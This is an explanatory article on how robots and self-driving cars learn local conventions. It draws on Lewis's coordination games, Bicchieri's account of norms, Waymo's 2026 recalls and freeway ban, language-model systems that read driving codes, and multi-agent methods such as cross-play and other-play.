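# How robots and self-driving vehicles learn the local conventions of the people they work with

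## Conventions, norms and laws, and the robot as newcomer

Robots and self-driving vehicles work among people who already have ways of passing each other, taking turns and sharing space, many of them local. Cars keep left in Britain and right in the United States, and one warehouse crew may shout before reversing a truck while another does not. A machine that senses and steers well can still get such things wrong, because it also needs to know what the people in a particular place expect. Learning those expectations is a problem for robotics and machine learning, though much of the vocabulary comes from philosophy and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

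*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a care robot on its first day in a residential home with a new member of staff, who has to learn where to walk without disrupting the residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these conventions down, but the new colleague learns them fairly soon by watching others and getting a few disapproving looks. The robot needs the same knowledge. Both are newcomers, meaning agents that enter a group whose conventions already exist.

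### What makes a practice a convention

The usual starting point for explaining conventions is *Convention* (1969), in which the American philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever met to agree on it. He begins with what game theorists call a coordination game, a situation in which everyone gains by matching the others' choices and more than one match would work. The matching actions may differ from each other. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, for example, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or neither did, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back and the other waits, though they could have chosen the called party or the older of the two to ring back. New residents heard about the rule from others or picked it up by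 experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped.

Under Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The last condition matters most. An Oberlin caller, for example, did not care about ringing back for its own sake. Lewis's stricter definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds that all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that people would have followed some other regularity just as willingly if the others had. Eating and sleeping don't meet this last requirement because people have no alternative to them.

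Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of the definition. Tyler Burge's objection is the most relevant to a newcomer. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional. That seems right, and it means that a robot cannot count on local people to point out their conventions, because they may not realise that there are alternatives. A looser definition avoids Burge's objection by treating a convention as one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each person follows because the others do.

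### Two drivers on a narrow road

Two drivers approach each other, and each keeps either to their own left or to their own right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and collide head-on if they don't. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses driving to illustrate Lewis's simplest game, in which each player gets 1 for a match and 0 for a failure. A collision is much worse than getting nothing, so here each driver gets −5 for a mismatch. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used the same values in a simulated traffic game, with +1 for reaching a destination and −5 for hitting another agent. In the table, the newcomer's payoff comes first in each cell.

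| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer keeps left** | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **Newcomer keeps right** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Suppose both drivers keep left. Either one who switches alone drops from 1 to −5, so this is an equilibrium. The same sum holds when both keep right. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either driver could gain 6 by switching. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers toss a coin and expect −2 each. Nobody would recommend it.)

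The two matches are equally good. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping left is an equally good argument for keeping right. Thinking harder does not help, because the newcomer should keep left if the other driver will, and the other driver will if they expect the newcomer to, which depends on what they think the newcomer expects of them. Lewis showed that reasoning about each other's expectations in this way can lead to a decision, but it has to start from some expectation, and the table does not provide one.

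Let *p* be the newcomer's confidence that the other driver keeps left. Keeping left has an expected payoff of *p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 5, and keeping right has an expected payoff of 1 − 6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = ½, where each comes to −2, so any evidence for one side is enough to decide between them. But if the newcomer may also stay parked, at a payoff of 0, driving on the left is worthwhile only when *p* is more than five-sixths, so a cautious machine with weak evidence stays at the kerb. Lewis argued more generally that the confidence a person needs depends on the stakes. In one of his examples, both players get 3 if they agree on the first option and 1 if they agree on the second, but lose 26 if the first player tries the first option and the second player does not follow. The first player therefore needs to be more than 90% sure that the second will follow before trying the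 first option.

Residents use precedent to break the tie between left and right. They have seen thousands of cars keep to one side, and they assume that the oncoming driver has too. A newcomer faces the same payoffs but has no precedents, so it can learn more from watching a few cars than from any amount of reasoning about the payoffs.

### Social norms and laws

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) describes conventions as solving problems in which self-interest already favours going along with everyone else. Keeping left roughly fits this description, because a driver loses nothing by it as long as the others do it. Social norms deal with situations in which people could gain jointly but are tempted to cheat. Queuing is closer to a social norm, because the person at the back would do better by walking to the front.

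For a social norm to hold, enough people must know the rule and prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do the same. Some people will follow it only if they also believe that others may punish them for breaking it. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso summarize these expectations as a belief about what people will do, which is enough for a convention, and a belief about what people ought to do, which a social norm also requires.

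A social norm is, for practical purposes, a shared expectation about permitted behaviour, upheld by others' reactions to violations. These reactions, called sanctions, can be anything from a frown to exclusion or a penalty, and they are mostly what an outsider can see of a norm. Bicchieri would add that some norms go unenforced, and that norms against doing something are hard for foreigners to learn because they never see the forbidden act. When sanctions do occur, they are therefore valuable evidence of a norm.

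A law is a rule that a public authority has written down and backs with formal penalties. Official guidance often mixes law with advice. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, marks legal duties with the word "MUST" and cites the relevant statute beside them. Keeping to the speed limit is a legal duty, while merging in turn at roadworks is only recommended, and only when traffic is very slow.

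Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, a social norm and a law at once. It is a convention for the reasons in the table. It is a social norm because a driver on the wrong side endangers other people, who blame that driver for it. Bicchieri contrasts this with the hand signals of traders on an exchange floor, where a trader who makes up new ones loses the trade and nobody else minds. It is also a law, but Lewis thought the highway patrol made the practice no less conventional, since he would drive on the left, with or without a patrol, if he expected everyone else to. The payoffs in the table support this. Suppose the law requires keeping left and fines anyone who keeps right, but everyone keeps right. A driver who joins them gets 1 minus the fine, and a driver who obeys the law gets −5, so obeying is the better choice only if the fine exceeds 6.

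Critics such as Margaret Gilbert think Lewis left out an essential part of convention, which is that people *ought* to conform and deserve reproach when they do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms because people resent someone who violates their expectations without benefiting anyone. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not an essential link. The dispute matters more to philosophers than to a robot, which will encounter many practices that some people treat as a convenience and others as an obligation.

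Conventions, norms and laws can also conflict, as they do over flashing headlights in Britain. Under rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code, drivers should flash their lights only to show that they are there, and should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. Many drivers evidently flash to give that invitation anyway. In *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, a petition to the UK Parliament from the 2010–2015 parliament, a member of the public wrote that almost everyone does, though this is an impression rather than a count. In a story from Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights*, an oncoming driver flashes, and Emily takes it as a signal to her and carries on. A driver waiting in a side road seems to take it the same way and pulls out in front of her, so she has to brake hard. A vehicle that knew only the written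 rule would misread what many drivers mean by a flash, but relying only on the habit could lead to a near miss like Emily's.

### How machines learn to act

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, an agent observes its immediate surroundings and the position of its goal, and the policy determines whether it pauses or steps in one of four directions. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, such as the +1 and the −5. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adds up the rewards that follow the agent's actions. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with better results more likely, so nobody has to label the correct step.

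An agent learning to drive in traffic needs other drivers to train with. In self-play, these are copies of itself or other agents training alongside it. Self-play has worked very well for two-player games of pure conflict such as Go, where any equilibrium will do because a player who has fully learned one is safe against every opponent. But the left-right game has two incompatible equilibria, and agents that train together will all learn whichever one they happen to reach.

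Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning instead of rewards. Supervised learning fits a model to examples paired with the right answer, which here is whatever a person did in the recorded situation. A model trained on recordings of a British driver keeps left because the driver did. It has little to guide it in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or trade-offs that would explain someone's behaviour. If a driver slows early for pedestrians and accepts a longer trip, the algorithm looks for weights on time and clearance that would make this driving close to the best available. A planner can then apply those weights on streets the driver never visited. However, inferring goals does not settle every question of convention. A British driver and an American driver may both want to arrive without crashing, and the table shows that this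 aim fits either side of the road, so the newcomer still has to find out which side everyone else drives on.

### Partners and strangers

Human-robot teaming usually means a shared task with a known partner, as when a robot passes parts to a fitter. Conventions between partners can be very small. Lewis borrowed David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat who fall into a rhythm they would find very hard to describe. Their convention involves only the two of them and lasts a few minutes. Partners also build up a history, but it can be ambiguous. Suppose you rang a friend yesterday, the line went dead, and you rang back. Today the friend rings you and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's success could mean that you should ring back, or that the original caller should. Similarly, if a robot fetched the spanner yesterday, that could mean that fetching is the robot's job, or that it is the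 job of whoever stands nearer the toolbox.

Brief encounters with strangers, in traffic or on a pavement, are a limited form of teaming. Two parties have to coordinate their movements for a few seconds, with no shared past and usually no conversation, so they rely on the assumption that the other has had similar experience. Lewis observed that someone who has driven all over the United States may infer that an oncoming driver has also mostly seen people keep right, even if the two have never seen the same cars. That inference fails when the oncoming driver is a newcomer, and the first driver may have no way to tell.

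### Skill, written rule and local convention

A newcomer can make mistakes because they lack skill, don't know a written rule, or don't know a local convention, and the remedies differ. A competent foreign driver in a British town, for example, may not know that street lights generally imply a limit of 30 mph, or 20 mph in Wales, unless signs show otherwise. They can't work this out from driving skill, but they can look it up. It is harder to learn what an oncoming van driver means by flashing the headlights, because the driver may not intend the official meaning, which is the one a newcomer would find by looking it up.

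People who know a convention do not always follow it. Bicchieri knew that people in England drive on the left, but she had formed her habits elsewhere. She describes having to pay special attention for the first few days of driving there, because the left side felt unnatural and a tired driver could easily make a dangerous mistake.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between skill and local knowledge in simulation. Their agents run errands in small grid worlds laid out as places such as cafés and shops, each with an arbitrary, unstated rule, such as which door to leave by. After 200 steps of acting and watching, the agents face new episodes under the same rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the task in 95.7% of episodes, but did so without breaking the rule in only 55.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without breaking the rule in 44.0% of episodes, which rose to 90.7% when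 the researchers told it the rule. Not knowing the rule therefore accounts for nearly 47 of the 56 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and a perfect score. The rest is mostly a problem of skill, since the model failed even when told the rule. The study tested language models in grid worlds with rules short enough to state in full, whereas in a care home someone would have to notice a rule before they could state it.

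## Rules written before the robot arrives

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the unstated rule of each grid world, its success rate roughly doubled. This suggests a simple remedy for a machine that doesn't know the local rules, which is to program them in before it arrives. Engineers have always done some of this, and they still do it for vehicles that learned most of their driving from data.

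### What engineers write down

A programmer can turn a traffic law such as "stop at a red light" into a condition that the software checks before it chooses a path. Few rules are absolute, though, since a driver may have to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) therefore rank the rules and score how badly each possible path breaks each one. In the simplest version, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves down the ranking only to break ties. Suppose "hit nothing" comes first, "stay out of closed lanes" second and "keep up with traffic" third. A vehicle stuck behind a queue will wait, even if a closed lane beside it is empty. With the second and third rules swapped, it would use the closed lane.

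Maps hold the restrictions that belong to particular places, such as a speed limit, a one-way street or the hours of a bus lane. Other rules are just numbers, including the distance to keep from the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive that distance from a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still reacting:

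*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the rear car's reaction time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the braking it can be relied on to apply afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the front car could brake. The first three terms together give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with *t* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 56.5 metres. Raising *b* to 6 cuts it to about 36 metres. The derivation holds anywhere, but someone has to choose the numbers. In a city where drivers pull into 30-metre gaps, a car set to keep 56.5 metres will keep dropping back.

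Indoor robots have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a designer programs a robot 60 cm wide to stay 1.2 metres from people, it needs a corridor 2.3 metres wide to pass someone who takes up 50 cm. In a two-metre corridor it will stop and wait, even if the person is willing to squeeze by.

Engineers also limit where and when a machine may operate. For a self-driving vehicle, these limits are called its operational design domain, and they cover the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, must get its domain approved. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo cites an expanded domain that the California Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025, and asks a second state regulator to approve the accompanying passenger safety plan.

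### The case for written rules

A written rule works as soon as the robot arrives. In the left-right game, a line in a configuration file can make a cautious newcomer confident enough to set off before it has seen any cars. Written rules can also cover the forbidden acts that Bicchieri's foreigners never see.

People can inspect written rules, too. An engineer can calculate the required gap for every pair of speeds and look for cases where the car would follow too closely. A regulator can read an operating limit and check whether the company kept to it. This is much harder with a trained network, because no single number in it sets the following distance.

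Operating limits are also quick to change. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concerns a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. These changes made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not teach them to recognise it.

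### Where the list runs out

The first problem is the number of rules. Ten yes-or-no facts about a junction, such as whether the lights work, whether someone is directing traffic and whether that person is in uniform, allow 1,024 combinations. Most of these need no special rule, but somebody has to work out which ones do. The motoring journalist Hogan raises a few candidates in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*: the car loses sight of the person directing traffic, someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, or the diversion leads onto a motorway that it may not use. Local people may not be able to complete the list either, as Burge's example suggests.

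Rules also change. In September 2023 Wales cut its default limit on roads with street lights from 30 to 20 mph, which made any older table of British speed limits wrong. A national change like that is announced well ahead, but a lane closure may last a few hours. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The closures had been planned, so a map could in principle have shown them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

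The filing attributes those May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Avoiding a hazard is usually right, but it becomes wrong when the only space to steer into is full of road workers. The remedy changed the priorities, improved recognition and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

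The right way to drive around a school bus depends on what the bus is doing. Waymo designed its system to avoid holding up buses, which is considerate while a bus is moving. But when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, other drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. The report mentions the design feature alongside the defect, though the feature may not explain every case. Waymo updated its software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

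Finally, some people can legally suspend the rules. A police officer's hand signal overrides a green light, and a road crew can close a lane that the map shows as open. Waymo had trouble with both kinds of authority in November 2026.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

California's highway patrol often uses a manoeuvre called a traffic break. As Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

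On Friday 6 November, officers were holding traffic in this way on northbound I-280 in the San Francisco area when a driverless Waymo came up to the line of cars. Reports differ on how determined it was to get past, but in all of them it tried and the police had to stop it. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, then moved back into line after officers swerved into the gap. Potter's version matches the highway patrol's account and video shot from the front row of traffic. Hogan describes a more determined attempt, writing that the car "tried to blow right by". Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder.

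On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November, the California DMV restricted the company's permits, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order became public on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing.

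The ban seems to have had more to do with construction zones than with the traffic break in the video, which Barmann (2026) blames in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists both November incidents among the DMV's reasons, but the department's spokesperson, whom Rivers quotes, described an "imminent hazard to public safety" arising from repeated incursions into active construction zones. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date.

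Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although California's order applied only within the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered these rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel.

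Two recalls followed on 19 November, covering what appears to be the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no permanent fix at the time, so it kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall covered junctions where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Cars could stop for a hand signal but fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer before something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that the hidden officer still wants traffic to wait. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

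### What the Waymo case is evidence of

Waymo trains much of its driving software on data, so these incidents are not necessarily failures of hand-written rules. In its filing on the construction-zone recall, Waymo does not say whether engineers gave other hazards the wrong priority or the software learned it in training. The incidents do show how hard it is to anticipate unusual situations, which a team has to do whether it writes rules or chooses training examples and test scenarios. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as meeting situations they have "no script to handle", which is true in the broader sense that developers did not anticipate those situations, even where the software learned from data.

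The June remedy, for example, improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Officers clearing debris from a freeway may not create anything that looks like one, so the improvement might not have applied on I-280. The incidents don't mean that Waymo's cars drive badly in general. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare manoeuvre.

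Hogan expects such gaps to close "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive by meeting new situations. Hogan's own story, though only one driver's recollection, suggests that people have an advantage here. Hogan had just moved to California and didn't recognize a traffic break, but guessed that an officer swerving across the road with flashing lights did not want to be passed, and stayed behind. Hogan didn't need a rule about traffic breaks because the officer's purpose was fairly clear.

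Authorities could also tell the vehicles directly. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state's 2026 regulations let emergency officials send a company an electronic request for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. That should help with a fire or a flooded district, but less with a moving roadblock, since a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes. On I-280 the officers improvised, and the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

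### Language models that read the driving code

If engineers cannot copy out every local rule, software could look up the rules when it needs them. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Boyi Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, LLaDA (Large Language Driving Assistant). LLaDA uses a language model with no extra training and can advise a human driver or adjust a self-driving vehicle's plan.

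Suppose a planner tuned in California reaches a red light in New York City where its route turns right. Drivers in California may turn right on red after stopping unless a sign forbids it, but drivers in New York City may do so only where a sign permits it. LLaDA would handle the case roughly as follows.

1. It takes in the usual plan, which is to stop, check for traffic and turn right on red.
2. It also takes in the location and a description of the scene, including anything unexpected. A person can write the description, or a model that interprets images can produce it.
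3. The language model picks out search terms, and the system uses them to find the relevant passages in the local driving code.
4. The language model reads those passages and revises the plan, so that the car waits for the green light.
5. In a self-driving vehicle, a motion planner turns the revised instruction into a path and a speed.

In a user study, Boyi Li and colleagues found that people considered LLaDA's instructions useful in unexpected situations. On recorded real-world driving, its adapted plans beat the baseline planners' plans on every measure the researchers used. However, the cars in a recording cannot react to a new plan, so the researchers could not test whether other drivers would have understood what the vehicle was doing.

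The approach deals well with two of the problems above. When a law changes, someone replaces a document instead of rewriting the software, and adding a new city only requires adding its rules. The approach also keeps some of the transparency of written rules, since an engineer can see which passage the system retrieved.

Later systems try to read the rules more carefully. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai and colleagues, 2024) searches a larger collection of regulations and safety guidance, then uses a language model to separate the mandatory rules from the advice before judging whether an action is legal and safe. A system reading Britain's Highway Code would need this step because the code mixes the two. *SafeAuto* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates traffic rules into logical statements, such as "a red light implies stopping", and gives each a weight. The software checks a proposed action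 against these statements and is much less likely to accept one that breaks a heavily weighted rule. This restores some of the precision of hand-written rules, but the check still depends on the car perceiving the light correctly.

Retrieval depends on perception in the same way. Past editions of California's driver handbook describe traffic breaks, and tell drivers to slow to the officer's speed and not to pass the patrol car until its emergency lights go off. So the convention that caused trouble on I-280 was written down. A system like LLaDA might have found the passage, but only if its description of the scene made clear that the patrol cars were holding traffic back. If it had described the scene as "police cars ahead, gap on the right", it could have retrieved a different passage.

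Even with better perception, a system that looks up rules in official documents would not find the unwritten ones there. If asked what an oncoming British driver means by flashing their headlights, it would find the Highway Code's official answer, which may not be what that driver means. Adding more documents would not help much, because most such conventions are never officially written down. For example, a driving code may recommend a two-second gap, but it won't include how small a gap local drivers accept when they join a busy road. A language model may have learned something about such habits from the rest of its training, but that knowledge is general and may not fit the town where the car is driving.

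## Habits acquired in training before meeting people

A robot can start work with conventions that nobody programmed, before it has encountered anyone in the building. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated building full of copies of itself. The copies have to pass each other in the corridors, so they settle on a side, and the robot will keep to that side in a real hospital. A language model gets its habits from the writing in its training data, and it also starts with expectations about how people will behave before it encounters anyone there.

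### Why self-play works for Go

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this makes an equilibrium learned in self-play safe against any opponent. If a human champion blunders, the program does even better.

A human's blunder helps the AI in a competitive game but hurts both players in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI moves and a human replies. In the competitive game, the AI goes right, where it will get 3 if the human plays well. The human plays badly, so the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI goes left because the pair can get 8 there, but the human picks the wrong reply and the pair gets 1, the lowest score available.

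In the left-right game, an agent trained with copies of itself that all kept left will crash into one trained with copies that all kept right, although neither has made a mistake by the standards of its own training.

### Cross-play

Researchers expose this problem by pairing agents that they trained separately, a method called cross-play. Suppose four training runs of the left-right game differ only in their random starting points. Runs A and B learn to keep left, while C and D learn to keep right.

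| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (left)** | 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| **B (left)** | 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| **C (right)** | −5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| **D (right)** | −5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and anyone who looked only there would think all four agents were perfect. The other twelve cells average −3. In general, let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the score when run *i* supplies the first player and run *j* the second. With *S* runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages as

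self-play = (1/*S*) Σ *J*(*i*, *i*)

cross-play = (1/*S*(*S* − 1)) Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

The difference between them, here 4, measures how much the agents rely on habits that only their training partners share.

This can also happen in real training runs. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents repeatedly in their traffic game, two incompatible conventions emerged, one for each side of the road. Conventions can differ much more in games that leave more room for private signals, such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent named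 a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner interpreted this as an instruction to play the second card.

Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human volunteers. If agents from the same training method can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people. A good score doesn't guarantee success with people, though, because people may behave differently from the agents.

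### What happened in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues ran tests with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In some of the five kitchen layouts the cooks mostly had to avoid bumping into each other, and in others they had to divide up the work.

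The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and got about 16 usable games per layout. They split the recordings in half and used behavioural cloning to fit a model of human play to each half. One model served as a training partner for a reinforcement-learning agent. The other stood in for an unfamiliar person during tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies, but with this stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

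Then 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because real people worked out what the self-play agents were trying to do and adapted, which the stand-in could not do.

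In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone on a given errand would go the same way round, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to take whichever route the person left free.

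Training with a human model is better than assuming that every partner is a copy of the learner, but the benefit depends on the model. The cloned players sometimes froze, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them act at random after three steps in one place. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared cloned players with real ones on how each pair divided the cooking and the deliveries, and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human behaviour. Even an accurate model would describe only the people in the recordings. A robot joining a particular kitchen needs to learn that kitchen's habits, such as which pot the regular staff leave free, and it can't learn them from recordings of strangers recruited online.

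### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no human data. They start with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get 1 point if they pull the same one. The levers are identical, so the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, self-play agents settle on one of the other nine, because a pair that trains together can agree on any of them. But two agents from separate training runs then match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that two strangers can each single out.

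Their method, other-play, finds this answer by using symmetries, which are relabellings that leave a game unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, and so is swapping left and right in the driving table. Self-play looks for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

the average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, the algorithm relabels the game separately for each agent at the start of every training episode. An agent that relies on "we always pull lever four" now fails most of the time, because its partner's lever four is probably a different lever.

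In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of shuffling the five colours. Adding other-play to the method that had scored 2.52 in cross-play raised its average to 15.32 and hardly changed its self-play scores. Other-play also raised the cross-play average of a stronger version, which also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, from 17.65 to 22.07. The best of these agents then played with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The club members averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Each pair of games, one with each agent, used the same deck, and the other-play agent won 15 of the 20 comparisons and lost three.

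The study was small, but the improvement was large. Other-play relies on two strong assumptions, however. The first is that the designer knows the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but much harder for a street. Any arbitrary choice missing from the list of symmetries can still become a private habit. For example, one of the Hanabi agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours would not prevent this.

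The second assumption is that the partner is a stranger in the same position. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. This helps two companies whose robots will meet, provided both know about the method. Wolski and colleagues found that the companies would not need to write the same code. They built 22 variants of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and dropped the half that played badly with their own training partners. The remaining agents scored 4.89 with agents from the same variant and 4.85 with agents from others. But a newcomer usually meets people who already have a convention. If everyone in a village already pulls the seventh lever, a visitor who reasons their way to the 0.9 lever will get nothing every time.

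### Training with a varied crowd

Another approach is to practise with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each of them at three points: before any training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
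2. Freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from them.

Partners from separate runs have different arbitrary habits, and the early versions are clumsy. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In *Overcooked*, the new agent and a program trained to imitate human players delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game when the agent's training had included the clumsy partners, but only 4.7 when it had included just the finished versions. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study with 114 people, the new agent made more deliveries than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it. It also used the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents used one much more than the other. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to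 know they needed to move around me".

Fictitious Co-Play relies on at least one simulated partner in the crowd resembling the real one. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large crowd, so later work tries to find better ways of generating partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a generative model that learns from simulated players and, where available, small amounts of human data, then produces new partners for training. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training, which looks for partners that the agent handles badly. In its user study, 40 people played on two of the most complex layouts. But if none of an agent's training partners stacks plates by the door, the agent may still not know how to respond to a real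 cook who does.

### Were these really clashes of convention?

Carroll and colleagues had noticed another possible explanation for their results. Self-play agents might have failed with people because they ended up in unfamiliar situations. If so, any training that covered more situations would help, even if it taught the agents nothing about people. The researchers thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

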